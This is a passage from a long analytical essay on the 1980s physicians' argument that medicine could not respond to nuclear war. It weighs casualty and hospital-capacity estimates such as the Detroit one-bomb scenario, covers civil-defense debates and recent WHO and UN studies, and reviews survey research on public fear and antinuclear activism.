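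Other physicians challenged the plan directly. In 1983 Jennifer Leaning of PSR and Langley Keyes edited *The Counterfeit Ark*, a collection of essays on crisis relocation. In it, Geiger wrote about the plan's medical and public health problems, and Irwin Redlener wrote about what it would mean for children. According to Abrams's figures, only about 273,000 hospital beds lay outside the cities. If the evacuation went perfectly and the attack then destroyed the city hospitals, 225 million people would share those beds. They would have a little over one bed per thousand people, down from five, before anyone in the countryside fell ill.

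The third difficulty is getting supplies and help to the injured. Abrams estimated that 14,000 units of whole blood and 47,000 units of red cells would survive, but that about 64 million of each would be needed. Four-fifths of the drug industry was in urban areas. Radiation would fog most of the x-ray film, so surgeons would have trouble seeing a fracture or a piece of glass before they operated.

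Fallout would also keep rescuers away during the hours when treatment matters most. About a third of the population would be in places where the dose rate began at 3,000 to 10,000 rads an hour. (For gamma rays, a rad is about the same as a rem.) Where the rate began at 3,000, it would still be 300 after seven hours, and a rescuer would receive a life-threatening dose in about half an hour. Two days after the explosion, a rescuer would receive that dose in about five hours. Meanwhile, patients would be getting worse. In one study of severe burns, 63 percent of patients who reached a hospital within two hours died, compared with 88 percent of those who took six to twenty-three hours.

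Many of the deaths would come later. Brody cites a prediction of 86 million immediate deaths, 50 million more in the following weeks from fallout, thirst, hunger and exposure, and 15 million from epidemics in the months after that. Radiation weakens people's resistance to infection, so an injury that a healthy person would survive could become fatal. Abrams cites an experiment on dogs in which 100 rads of radiation killed none, a burn over a fifth of the body killed 12 percent, and the two together killed 75 percent.

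Countries outside the war would also suffer. In ten developing countries Abrams examined, foreign firms supplied about three-quarters of the medicines, mostly from the United States and Europe. Miller reports a 2012 IPPNW estimate that even a regional war between India and Pakistan could put enough soot into the upper atmosphere to ruin harvests and threaten more than two billion people with famine.

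These later deaths are the least certain part of the argument, as Huntington had said of any judgment about the world after the first thirty days. Some of the doctors' claims were speculative, such as the college's suggestion that radiation-resistant microbes might multiply, mutate and cause uncontrollable epidemics. Preparation might also do more good in this later period than in the first week. According to *Public health and nuclear winter*, a medical response to the explosions may not be feasible, but people could survive the cold and hunger that follow, especially if governments prepared for them.

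The argument concludes that doctors' only duty is prevention, which is how they reason about any disease they cannot cure. But doctors cannot learn from medicine which policy prevents a war. Someone who trusted deterrence could accept every number above and conclude that the country needed more missiles. The American College of Physicians recommended continued international talks on mutual disarmament. Many reasonable people shared that political judgment, but burn statistics cannot establish it. Brody thought doctors could speak with authority about casualties and inadequate care, but he admitted that nothing in their training made them experts on foreign affairs or arms negotiations.

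### One bomb on Detroit

The best-known worked example is based on OTA's 1979 study for Congress, in which OTA imagined a one-megaton bomb exploding 6,000 feet above Detroit on a clear night, with no warning and no attack anywhere else. Of the area's 4.3 million people, 470,000 would die and 630,000 would be injured. Abrams calculated what the injured would need by taking 2 percent of each resource required in his full-scale war scenario, since 630,000 is about 2 percent of the 32 million injured in that scenario.

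About 409,000 of the injured would have burns. The critical cases, people burned over more than a fifth of their bodies, would need about 42,000 burn beds, and Michigan would have 41 left. The whole country had 135 burn units with 1,346 beds, of which about 1,333 would remain. Even if all of those beds were empty and every patient could reach a burn unit, there would be about 31 critical patients for each bed. A summary of the symposium volume, *The medical implications of nuclear war*, puts the need at about forty times the national supply. Beds would also free up slowly, since the average stay in one military burn unit was 61 days.

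The size of the doctor shortage depends on whether doctors from other states could reach the injured. Abrams credited Michigan with 4 percent of the nation's medical resources and assumed that 76 percent of them would survive. Applied to doctors, those percentages leave about 11,300 in the state, or one for every 56 injured people. If doctors could come from across the country, each would have fewer than two injured people to treat. Abrams wrote that enough medical staff would be available nationally "if they could be transported to the stricken area." He thought the Michigan figures were probably closer to the truth, because the bomb would wreck the roads and other states would need their doctors for their own patients.

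The table extends his method to four cities hit at once. The bed column assumes that hospitals send every existing patient home.

| Attack and source of help | Injured people | Injured per surviving doctor | Patients needing a bed, per bed left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One megaton on Detroit, help from Michigan only | 630,000 | 56 | 9 |
| One megaton on Detroit, help from the whole country | 630,000 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
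| Four such explosions, help from the whole country | 2.5 million | 7 | 1.1 |
| Abrams's full-scale war | 32 million | 663 | 64 |

At the usual occupancy of 73 percent, the United States had about 360,000 free hospital beds. One bomb on Detroit would leave enough patients to fill 352,000 of them, if ambulances and aircraft could carry the patients there.

### Inadequate care and useless care

The physicians' message combined two claims that are easy to confuse. The strong claim is that nothing useful can be done for the victims of a nuclear attack. The weak claim is that care would be so inadequate that most people who needed treatment would not get it. The American College of Physicians made the weak claim when it said there could be no "adequate" preparedness, and within a few lines it at least came close to the strong one by calling medical planning for nuclear war "futile."

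Triage, sorting casualties to decide whom to treat first, shows why inadequate care can still be worth giving. Jennifer Leaning's chapter "Burn and Blast Casualties" (Institute of Medicine, 1986) gives the example of a hospital with ten units of blood. One critically wounded man might recover if he got all ten, but the same blood would ensure the recovery of five other people who need two units each, so the doctors should treat the five. If the hospital had only two units for ten patients in shock, it should give them to one or two people, because a fifth of a unit each would help nobody.

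Hiatt's most famous case was a 22-year-old man with third-degree burns over 85 percent of his body, who received 147 units of red blood cells and 281 units of plasma, had six operations and died on the thirty-third day. The case shows very well how much care one burned person can need, but it is a poor guide to what doctors could achieve after an explosion, because they would give such a man painkillers if they had any and use the blood for others. At two units each, his red cells would have been enough for 73 people.

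The strong claim is false for a single explosion. In the Detroit example, about 3.2 million people, three-quarters of the population, would be unhurt. They could shelter from fallout, stop bleeding, carry water and drive the injured to hospitals in other states. More recent medical writing supports this. According to *The nursing profession*, the great majority of people in most large cities might survive a detonation, and emergency planning could reduce deaths. *Justification for a Nuclear Global Health Workforce* traces the idea that nuclear war leaves few survivors to the 1950s, and predicts that a great many burned and wounded people would survive the explosion but receive almost no care or pain relief.

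The weaker claim, that medical care would fall far short of the need, holds even for an attack on one city. *Readiness for Radiological and Nuclear Events among Emergency Medical Personnel* predicts "a nearly complete insufficiency" of care for burns, wounds and radiation sickness after an urban detonation. It also found that 37 percent of the emergency workers surveyed did not know what protective equipment to wear when treating a contaminated patient, a gap in knowledge that training can correct.

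The effects of a limited attack would depend on its targets. Four bombs on large cities would create a need for more hospital beds than the country had, so the weak claim would hold for the whole nation and not only for the places hit. An attack on missile fields and other military bases would cause fewer burns and more of its harm through fallout, so shelter would matter much more than surgery. *The Consequences of "Limited" Nuclear Attacks on the United States*, which Daugherty, Levi and von Hippel presented at the 1985 symposium, counted fallout along with blast and heat. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Forrow, Blair and colleagues, 1998) examined an accidental launch, which would also be far smaller than a full exchange. In both studies' scenarios, much of the country would still be working, and the strong claim fails there too, though the dead and injured might number in the millions.

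In Abrams's full-scale war, the weak claim is beyond reasonable dispute, but the strong claim is still not literally true. The country would have 61,000 units of blood and red cells left. At two units per patient, they might save about 30,000 people if someone could keep the blood cold and deliver it. That is about one in a thousand of the injured, and a doctor could hardly call it a medical response to the war.

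Physicians often reached the strong claim, that there would be no medical response, by assuming that an attack on one city was part of a larger war. In *Emergency Response to Nuclear Accident and Attack*, Leaning-Link, Kling and Lord (1985), writing from PSR, analyzed a bomb over a single American city "in the setting of a strategic nuclear exchange." This assumption was reasonable, since few people in 1985 expected the Soviets to attack only one city, but it ruled out all outside help from the start. Listeners who heard only about the one bomb would not know why no help was coming.

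### The college that asked for both

In its position paper, the American College of Physicians also urged that medical staff learn to sort casualties and to treat blast, burn and radiation injuries, though the paper's conclusion about futility tends to overshadow this request. The college had in mind radiation accidents, especially the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, after which patients asked doctors many questions they could not answer. It wanted medical schools to teach the subject, and it supported a call for state health departments to train special units and test them in drills.

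The college called disaster planning sensible for accidents but futile for war. Yet surgeons trained to treat burns and blast wounds after an accident would know how to treat them after a single bomb. The college's training program would therefore have helped in the nuclear attack where medicine could do most, a case the college didn't discuss in its paper. Its Detroit example, which used lower casualty figures than Abrams did, had 500,000 injured people and at most 5,000 relatively undamaged beds nearby. The college concluded that the area could take in 1 percent of the injured, without counting beds elsewhere.

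The college also expected information about accidents and information about nuclear war to have opposite effects. Sleeping pill use near Three Mile Island had more than doubled, and the college thought that teaching the public about accidents might reduce such stress. It expected teaching them about nuclear war to raise their "level of consciousness" until political leaders came to the bargaining table. The two expectations are consistent if people can do something about an accident themselves and can affect a war only through their leaders, but the college offered no evidence for either reaction.

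### Doctors who disagreed

Some physicians thought the campaign was dangerous. Civil defense supporters circulated a resolution under the name of the California Medical Association. It said that even an all-out war would probably leave "many pockets of survivors who are relatively unscathed" and called it appalling that organized medicine had made no plans to help them. It asked for statewide plans and a similar resolution from the national medical association. This is a fair reply to the claim that planning is useless, because Abrams's own figures include 61 million uninjured people, who would still need care for heart attacks, childbirth and infected wounds.

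Physicians for Civil Defense's *Activist Doctors Still Disseminating Flawed, Dangerous Advice on Nuclear Weapons* (2015) is the fullest statement of the dissenters' reasons. It accuses PSR of predicting millions of casualties on the assumption that nobody takes any protective measures. The group's president, Jane Orient, said that basic knowledge alone could save millions. The statement also credits mutual deterrence, not doctors, with keeping the peace, and holds PSR responsible for destroying the American civil defense program.

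Orient's group is right that casualty estimates depend on what people do beforehand. Shelter can prevent injuries, whereas the physicians' arithmetic mostly concerned treating them. Shelter could spare millions of people, but the medical system would still collapse. Even if shelters had prevented all 23 million cases of radiation sickness in Abrams's scenario, there would still be 14 million people with burns and wounds, nearly 300 for each surviving doctor.

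The charge that PSR destroyed civil defense is much weaker, because the program had stayed small through years when PSR barely existed. Orient herself doesn't blame only PSR. In Physicians for Civil Defense's *Asymmetry a Problem at Summit with North Korea*, she describes the government throwing away millions of dollars' worth of radiation instruments in the 1990s, cites official and public apathy, and calls the leading voices of the medical profession "partly responsible." The group also dismisses nuclear winter as discredited, citing a 2003 lecture by the novelist Michael Crichton, which is weak support for rejecting a subject that scientists still study.

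Other doctors accepted a role in preparing for war. In 1982 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed both a Pentagon official's argument for reserving civilian hospital beds for military casualties and PSR's argument against it, as Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1982) reported.

### What the listener was to do instead

Brody, a family physician in Michigan, gave the plainest explanation of what the message meant for doctors. He imagined the government promoting cigarettes and fatty food, and then running a campaign called "You Can Survive Coronary Disease" that told men over forty to take four aspirin a day. A doctor who handed out the aspirin would help to sell the policy, and Brody argued that a doctor who took part in civil defense would help to sell nuclear policy in the same way.

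The analogy is strongest as an argument about endorsement, because people trust doctors and may take their cooperation as proof that a plan is sound. It is weaker as an argument about benefit, because if aspirin prevented some heart attacks, a conscientious doctor could prescribe it and still campaign against cigarettes. Brody answered that civil defense might make war more likely. He argued that if doctors and hospitals refused to take part, the gaps in the plans would be obvious, and leaders would have to assume that any nuclear war meant unacceptable casualties. He also argued, without giving an example, that if doctors cooperated, the government might take greater risks and put less effort into arms control.

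He therefore asked doctors to learn the medical facts, answer questions from patients and community groups, and refuse all work on local civil defense plans. He also asked them, as citizens, to question candidates who favored "limited" nuclear war, a large civil defense program or a halt to arms control talks. He warned them against doing nothing, and against crusading as if a medical degree made their political views correct.

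Brody also told his readers not to count on shelters. A fallout shelter would need food, clean water, sanitation and its own power for up to four weeks, and people might have fifteen minutes to reach it. In a blast zone, he wrote, an ordinary underground shelter would become a death trap as the firestorm took its oxygen. This describes a city attacked without warning quite well, but a rural family could get most of the protection they needed by staying under three feet of earth for two weeks with stored water.

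Brody needed the claim about shelters because the claim about hospitals does not by itself weaken people's belief that they can protect themselves. Someone who believes every number in Abrams's paper might reasonably stock the basement more carefully, because no doctor will come.

Brody wrote that physicians could do everything possible and still fail to prevent a war, but that war would almost certainly come if everyone who ought to be concerned did nothing. This gives readers some reason to think that joint action matters, but very little reason to think that their own contribution does. The American College of Physicians asked even less of ordinary citizens, who were to become better informed so that leaders would feel the pressure. Neither Brody nor the College offered laypeople an immediate task comparable to filling water jugs.

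### New studies of nuclear war and health

Medical journals still publish this argument. Abbasi, Ali and colleagues, including the chief editors of the *British Medical Journal*, the *Lancet*, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, wrote *Reducing the risks of nuclear war* (2023) for health professionals. By then, official studies had lapsed for decades. The World Health Organization (WHO) published reports on nuclear war and health services in 1983 and 1987 and another on the effects of nuclear weapons in 1993.

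In May 2025 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, asked for an update of all three reports. Twelve countries proposed the draft resolution, the World Health Assembly's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025), including Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons, and the Marshall Islands, where the United States did. It calls for a progress report in 2029. The Assembly passed it by 86 votes to 14, with 28 abstentions, though it had once been unanimous in calling nuclear weapons the greatest immediate threat to health, according to IPPNW's *Effects of nuclear war on public health* (2025). Chuck Johnson of IPPNW attributed the European votes against the measure to NATO's influence, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO gets mandate to update its work on health impacts*.

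The United Nations is working on a separate, faster study. In December 2024 the General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel. Its mandate, given on the UN disarmament office's page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, is to examine physical effects and social consequences from the first days to decades afterward, including those for climate, farming, public health and the world economy. The panel's 21 members are due to report to the General Assembly in 2027. The last comparable UN study dates from 1988, according to the UN's *Secretary-General Appoints independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

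The panel has published no findings yet. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) shows that it was still gathering the views of governments and outside experts in April 2026 and had scheduled a session in Geneva for that September. Its deputy chair, Tomonaga, an atomic bombing survivor, has said he hopes to show that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race," according to Jiji Press' *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair*. None of the casualty estimates from the 1980s went that far. The panel's work on climate and food will be most relevant to deaths in the months and years after a war, which the physicians of the 1980s could only guess at.

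In May 2026 the World Health Assembly approved its first resolution on radiation and health, which covers protection, preparedness and response in emergencies, according to WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly daily update* (2026). In 1982 the American College of Physicians had similarly asked doctors to train for radiation accidents and to work to prevent nuclear war.

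## Surveys of the public, antinuclear activists and survivalists

The physicians' message could push people toward politics by destroying their hope of survival only if they still had some hope. Many had little, as Americans had been losing confidence since the 1950s, long before Caldicott revived PSR in 1978. Even so, large majorities continued to support civil defense, equally large majorities supported a nuclear freeze, and very few people acted on either view.

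### When Americans stopped expecting to survive

Americans were divided about how safe they were from atomic attack in the first years of the nuclear age. Lyons reports in *Facing Fear in America* that two months after the Second World War ended, 53 percent of Americans told Gallup that the country could develop a way to protect itself from atomic bombs, and 22 percent said it could not. In 1951, half of the people Gallup surveyed said they would feel unsafe in their own community during an atomic war, and 42 percent said they would feel safe. Fiske reports that 68 percent of people in an early 1950s survey thought the military would protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage. These questions differ too much to show a trend, but none of the answers suggests that the public felt hopeless.

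The best evidence of a trend is that the share of people who rated their own chances of surviving as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in 1983. Lyons reports that several months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Gallup asked people what chance they would have of living through an all-out nuclear war. Fifty-two percent said poor, 37 percent said "just 50-50," and 5 percent said very good.

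So about 12 points of the 30-point rise had happened some fifteen years before Caldicott revived PSR. The other 18 came sometime in the next two decades. If they came at an even pace, which is roughly how Fiske describes the change, 13 or 14 came before 1978 and only 4 or 5 while PSR's speakers were touring. If opinion didn't change until 1978, the campaign could have contributed to all 18, along with Reagan's rhetoric, the new missiles and the news coverage of both.

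The first PSR published its papers on an attack on Boston in May 1962, a few months before the missile crisis, and this timing could support the redirection hypothesis. But the papers appeared in a medical journal, and far more people had received Kennedy's shelter booklet or watched the crisis on television. Either could have convinced them that their chances were poor.

Fiske suggests that people lost confidence in the military's protection because they thought the Soviet Union was ahead in the arms race and that nobody could keep a nuclear war limited. The weapons had also changed. Survey respondents in the early 1950s could picture bombers carrying a few atomic bombs, and they talked about food shortages, broken transport and low morale after an attack. By the 1980s most people did not expect to live to see such things. Much of the lost confidence may have been a sound judgment about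 bigger arsenals and faster missiles.

The first step of the hypothesis, that the physicians lowered people's belief in survival, therefore has little support for the country as a whole. By 1978 their message probably confirmed what most of the audience already thought. The lectures may still have changed the minds of the minority who rated their chances as even or better, but national polls are too coarse to detect such a change.

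### Civil defense before and after the campaign

Gallup's question did not measure personal protective efficacy, because a person can rate his chances as poor and still think a shelter would improve them. Jiri Nehnevajsa, a sociologist at the University of Pittsburgh, came closer in two national surveys he analyzed for FEMA.

In the last weeks of 1978, when PSR's revival had barely begun, interviewers for the first survey spoke face to face with 1,620 adults for about an hour each. About 77 percent of them lived in places the Defense Department classed as high-risk. Nehnevajsa (1983) explains in *Some Ecological Contexts of Attitudes Concerning Issues of Civil Defense* that a program has little credibility if people expect the same chance of survival with it as without it. The interviewers therefore asked about the chances of surviving a war "next week," and the chances of survival in fallout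 shelters, in blast shelters and after relocation.

People in high-risk areas were less hopeful than people elsewhere about surviving a surprise attack, a war the following week, or a stay in a fallout shelter. But they found crisis relocation slightly more desirable and were slightly more likely to say they would leave on their own. Protection motivation theory would predict this, since people who live near a target have the most to gain by leaving. This counts somewhat against the redirection hypothesis, because the people with the least hope of surviving at home were, if anything, more in favor of the government's plan.

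Answers also varied with county income. People in poorer counties were more optimistic about shelters and more willing to relocate if a president advised it, while people in richer counties saw more danger from targeting and fallout. Income may be correlated with risk, and the sample was too small for Nehnevajsa to examine more than one feature of a county at a time.

The second survey reached 1,595 adults by telephone in May and June 1987, after the freeze campaign had faded. Nehnevajsa's *Some Issues in Emergency Management* (1987) compares the results with those of 1978. Support for a national evacuation plan went from 78.2 to 76.7 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Slightly more people than before said they would leave home. In 1987, 58.5 percent said they would go on their own if war threatened, and 73.1 percent said they would go if the president recommended it.

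Nehnevajsa also asked how many Americans would survive under different conditions. On an index from 0 to 1, the average answer was 0.27 without protective programs and 0.58 with the most extensive ones. If the index is read as a share of the population, the public roughly agreed with FEMA's director, who had told Congress that 30 percent would survive under the current program. He had put survival after relocation at 80 percent, so the public expected less from protection than he did, but they still expected it to roughly double the number of survivors.

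Most people evidently did not accept the physicians' stronger claim, that nothing useful could be done. In 1987, 76.2 percent agreed that civil defense measures "do save many lives," and 80 percent disagreed with the statement that no program makes sense because it could not save enough lives. Some people agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, which would have raised the first figure but lowered the second. FEMA paid for the survey and had an interest in the results, and Nehnevajsa presents them as an answer to its critics. He also switched from personal interviews to the telephone, and the comparison has no data from 1982 or 1983, so support for evacuation may have dipped while the physicians were most active and then recovered.

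However, far fewer people came to expect the days of warning that crisis relocation depended on. The share expecting more than three days' warning of an attack fell from 20.7 percent in 1978 to 1.9 percent in 1987, while the share expecting no warning rose from 19.6 to 38 percent. 57.4 percent doubted there would be time to evacuate. Many people evidently supported a plan they did not expect to have time to use. Nehnevajsa's explanation is that they assumed a president would order an evacuation only if there was enough time to carry it out.

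Most of the public did not see shelters and arms control as alternatives, as the redirection hypothesis implies when it predicts that a person who gives up on one will turn to the other. Fiske puts support for a mutual freeze at 77 percent, almost exactly the share that supported an evacuation plan in both of Nehnevajsa's surveys. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 54 percent must have said yes to both, because opponents of one or the other could total no more than 46 percent. In 1987 people named a fair arms agreement as the best way to reduce the danger of war but rejected the idea that such agreements could replace civil defense.

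### Fear without worry or action

People thought nuclear war would be terrible but not especially likely. In Fiske's review, respondents in local samples put the chance of one in their lifetimes at about one in three in Pittsburgh and one in two in Chicago. Nationally, about a quarter of people in 1983 thought a nuclear war within ten years very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely, and a quarter fairly likely. The rest thought it very likely or had no opinion.

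Fiske combines the Pittsburgh estimate with people's low hopes of survival and concludes that they were in effect giving themselves about one chance in three of dying in a nuclear attack. She compares them to a friend with cancer who had similar odds. The friend admitted to fear when asked, but rarely thought about the disease, sought no support and did not change how she lived. Most Americans similarly reported fear, terror or sadness when an interviewer raised the subject of nuclear attack, but otherwise seldom worried about it.

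Support for a freeze varied unusually little by sex, age, income or education, which suggests that the idea had not spread mainly through lectures, where audiences would have been more educated than average. Men and older people were, however, more willing than others to accept the use of nuclear weapons. The public supported a freeze by both sides but not by the United States alone.

Most people did not write to an official or a newspaper, sign a petition, or join or give money to an antinuclear group. The largest antinuclear demonstration of the period brought an estimated three-quarters of a million people to New York on June 12, 1982. That was about a third of one percent of the population, as Darland (1985) notes in *Attitudes Toward Nuclear Disarmament and Antinuclear Activism*. The freeze therefore had well over a hundred supporters for every marcher.

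Fiske defended the people who did nothing. Most of them took little part in any kind of politics and doubted that their actions could affect nuclear policy. If they were right, staying home and not worrying was rational. She thought no one could prove them wrong, because informed people disagree about whether citizens' protests help prevent war. In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), Fiske also warned psychologists who were active on nuclear issues against assuming that everyone secretly shared their alarm. Her warning applies equally to the idea that psychic numbing was holding back a frightened public, because if most people were not very worried, there was less fear to redirect.

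### Activists and survivalists

In 1983 the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw published the study most directly relevant to the link between protection and politics. They compared antinuclear activists, survivalists and ordinary residents of the Chicago area, asking how likely a nuclear war was, whether people could prevent it, whether they could survive it, and who was responsible for it. They also measured locus of control, or whether people think they or outside forces determine what happens to them. Fiske's summary of the results does not give the size of the groups or the strength of the correlations.

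The table sets out the results, using Fiske's review for the general public.

| | Antinuclear activists | Survivalists | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can citizens help prevent nuclear war? | Yes | No | Mostly no |
| Would they survive one? | No | Yes | Mostly no |
| Who is responsible? | Governments create the risk, and citizens should prevent it | Historical forces | |
| Do they feel in control of their own lives? | Yes | No | |
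| How worried are they? | More than average in several studies | Not very | Not very |

Activists and the public had the same low hopes of survival, but they differed over whether citizens could prevent a nuclear war. If losing hope of survival were enough to make people campaign, most of the country would have been campaigning by 1983. Suppose that two in every hundred adults were activists, and that both were among the 70 who rated their chances as poor. The other 68 had then lost hope without becoming active. Losing hope may still have mattered to the few who already believed in political action, but it cannot be what distinguished them from the rest of the public.

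Tyler and McGraw found that survivalists, who dug shelters and stored food, felt little control over their lives, a result Fiske calls surprising. It would make sense if they saw war as something they could prepare for but not prevent. They thought war fairly likely, and some felt safe enough not to worry about it.

Survivalists had the most faith in shelters and also the least faith in politics. This suggests that a doctor who convinced a survivalist that his shelter was useless would have been more likely to make him fatalistic than to get him to sign a freeze petition, because the survivalist would still have believed that citizens could not stop the war. Survivalists were a tiny group, though, and a householder who had only thought about stocking the basement might have reacted differently.

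### Concrete images and a sense of political power

In the early 1980s, Fiske, Felicia Pratto and Mark Pavelchak telephoned people in Pittsburgh and asked what they imagined when they thought of nuclear war. The answers contained about twice as much abstract as concrete content, and more about ruined buildings than about injured people. One person said, "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up." Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, speak almost entirely of human suffering.

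People who had acted against nuclear weapons, such as by writing to a member of Congress or giving money, pictured nuclear war in more detail, including dismembered bodies, screaming people and miles of rubble. They thought about it often, for several minutes a day. Fiske suspected that thinking often about the subject produced the vivid images, which would make them partly a result of being involved. That would weaken the support these results seem to give Caldicott's street-by-street descriptions of the damage. Another study she cites found that abstract images might go with activism too.

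Several studies in Fiske's review link activism to political efficacy. Using protection motivation theory, Wolf, Gregory and Stephan found that people were more likely to intend to act if they thought political action worked and they were personally capable of it. Thinking that war was both likely and severe also predicted intention to act. Fiske calls the correlation between efficacy and intention "substantial by social science standards," but gives no figure.

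For her master's thesis, Darland collected questionnaires in East Lansing, Michigan, from 34 activists, nine of them from the local PSR chapter, and from 59 other people. She measured activism by asking about fifteen activities and scoring each from 0, for people who would never do it, to 5, for people who did it regularly. The table shows how strongly some of her other measures correlated with activism, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

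| What Darland measured | Correlation with activism |
|---|---|
| Disagreement with current nuclear policy | .74 |
| Concern about nuclear war | .73 |
| Expected likelihood of nuclear war | .66 |
| Conventional political activity | .65 |
| Severity of the threat, including disbelief in civil defense | .57 |
| Efficacy, mostly political | .50 |
| Expected length and extent of the destruction | .34 |

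Efficacy had a correlation of .50 with activism, so it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Concern and opposition to government policy were more closely related to activism. The amount of destruction people expected, the belief the physicians' lectures addressed most directly, had the weakest relationship. Activists averaged 21.5 out of a possible 24 on that measure and the others averaged 18.7. Both groups already expected a great deal of destruction, so the measure left little room to tell them apart.

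Darland's numbers probably exaggerate how strong these links were among Americans in general. More than a third of her sample were activists, compared with a tiny fraction of the country, and mixing two very different groups makes correlations larger. With only 93 people, the true correlation for efficacy could be anywhere from about .33 to .64 even if the sample had been random, which it was not. Thirty-nine of the 59 nonactivists were students in a course on social movements, and the activists were on average nine years older and had two more years of education. Darland thought the students' interest in the subject would make the groups look more alike than they should.

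Her measures were also so closely correlated that a single factor accounted for 84 percent of their shared variance. People who scored high on efficacy were usually also concerned, opposed to Reagan's policy and active in ordinary politics, and 93 questionnaires are not enough to tell which of these mattered most.

Other researchers did not find that a general sense of control goes with activism. *Examination of psychological variables related to nuclear attitudes and nuclear activism*, a doctoral dissertation based on questionnaires from 143 women and 90 men, found no significant correlation between internal locus of control and activism. Greater knowledge of nuclear weapons did correlate with activism, whatever a person's attitude toward the weapons. This seems to contradict Tyler and McGraw, but a study of abortion activists that Darland cites may explain the difference. It found that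 activism was related to a belief that people can control political events, but not to the broad measure of control.

If political efficacy is separate from a general feeling of control, it is probably also separate from the belief that one can protect one's family. Convincing people that they cannot protect their families would then not automatically increase their political efficacy, and a speaker would have to build it in some other way.

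In a 1977 study that Darland also describes, the political scientist Alan Marsh found that the people most willing to protest combined a strong sense of political efficacy with low trust in the government. People with little sense of efficacy would not act whatever they thought of the government, and people with high efficacy and high trust saw no need to. By showing that the official survival figures ignored burn beds and blood, the physicians may have given capable citizens a reason to think that officials were incompetent or misleading. That could bring those citizens to a meeting even if they had never planned to build a shelter. Darland's data fit this idea, since disagreement with policy had the highest correlation in her table. However, she dropped her own measure of trust because several people objected to the questions or reinterpreted them.

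### Concern and despair among high-school seniors

Teenagers' answers show that worrying about nuclear war differs from feeling hopeless about it. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, describes a 1986 study in which Diamond and Bachman analyzed surveys of American high-school seniors from 1975 to 1984. They defined nuclear concern by how often a student worried about the risk of nuclear war. Students high in nuclear despair thought nuclear or biological annihilation was likely and the human race would probably not survive.

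Concern and despair were uncorrelated. Students high in concern were more interested in government and social issues and more inclined to take part in politics. Students high in despair were less interested in government, distrusted many political institutions and avoided ordinary political activity. They were also more likely to feel worthless, cut off from their communities and dissatisfied with life.

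This is some of the best evidence for the fatalist account, because the students in despair held the beliefs that a frightening lecture might produce, and they took less part in politics. Yet the adult activists also expected to die in a nuclear war, and some studies found that they thought war more likely than other people did. The activists, however, believed that citizens could prevent it. Diamond and Bachman's definition of despair does not take that belief into account, so it may group future activists with students who had given up.

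In 1985 the psychologist Scott Hamilton and his colleagues at Colorado State University sorted people by their attitudes to the nuclear threat. One group, the "altruistic fatalists", thought nuclear war was quite possible and could not be prevented. They reported little anxiety and believed that in the meantime they should work for the good of humanity. Disarmists, who wanted to get rid of the weapons, reported the most thought, worry and anxiety of any group.

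Powell adds that the public's expectation of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was already falling when *The Day After* appeared. The freeze campaign also grew fastest in 1982. The campaign could have raised public alarm, the alarm could equally have produced the campaign, or Reagan's first year in office could have produced both. Powell also found that people's fears of nuclear war depended on more immediate worries, such as unemployment and the economy.

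### Why the comparisons cannot settle cause and effect

All these studies compare different people at one time, or different samples over time, so activism could have lowered people's hopes of survival rather than the reverse. Members of the East Lansing PSR chapter showed films and gave talks about the medical effects of nuclear war, and a year of that would probably leave anyone with a bleaker view of survival and more vivid images of burns. Chairing a meeting or seeing a town official change his mind could likewise increase a member's sense of political efficacy.

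The activists may also have been different before they joined. Darland found that people who already followed and took part in conventional politics were considerably more active against nuclear weapons, which supports this explanation. Fiske also reports that activists felt encouraged by family, friends and people they admired. Someone whose friends are going to a freeze meeting may go along, hear a doctor speak there and later remember the speech as the reason for becoming active.

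Another problem is that the samples were local. Tyler and McGraw worked around Chicago, Fiske and her colleagues in Pittsburgh, and Darland in a university town. Researchers also found activists through organizations, so they mostly missed people who had heard a physician, joined a group, decided it was useless and left. This would make activists look more confident than the people whom the lectures had drawn in.

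The national polls avoid these sampling problems, but Gallup and FEMA's researchers interviewed new people each time. The polls therefore cannot show whether the individuals who lost hope of surviving were the ones who later wanted a freeze. The steady level of freeze support makes a large overall effect unlikely, but it does not rule out a strong effect on a few thousand people, who could build a movement if they were committed.

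### Research since the Cold War

Later researchers have done little to fill these gaps. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, searched two large databases and, from 18,505 records, kept 256 articles that reported how people respond to nuclear weapons. Fiske, who had reviewed the field forty years earlier, is a co-author. The articles were published between 1987 and January 2024, most of them around the end of the Cold War or after 2020, with few in between.

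Only 57 of the 256 articles (22 percent) used samples that represented the general population, and more than a quarter used students. Only nine articles (4 percent) studied activists, the group that matters most for the redirection hypothesis. Researchers preregistered only four studies, publishing their plans before they collected data, although hardly any psychologists did this before the 2010s. The 256 articles cover 643,803 people, but 284,012 of them come from a single analysis of votes on the nuclear freeze.

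Researchers also rarely built on one another's work. Of the 483 authors, 404 published only one article on the subject, and many wrote their own questions. Only 22 articles used tested scales to measure beliefs about nuclear weapons, and eight used them to measure feelings. Some of those scales measure beliefs about people's chances of survival, the effectiveness of shelters, and whether they themselves, powerful others or chance shape nuclear policy. A researcher could have tested the redirection hypothesis by using these scales before and after a physician's lecture.

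Since about 2012, research on the subject has moved from psychology toward political science. Researchers now mostly ask people whether they would approve of using nuclear weapons in a conflict, or which policies they support, and seldom study why someone joins a campaign. Kause told the Association for Psychological Science, for its article *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*, that there is little psychological research on what drives nuclear activism, even though nuclear activists have won two recent Nobel prizes. She said climate change researchers have paid much more attention to activism.

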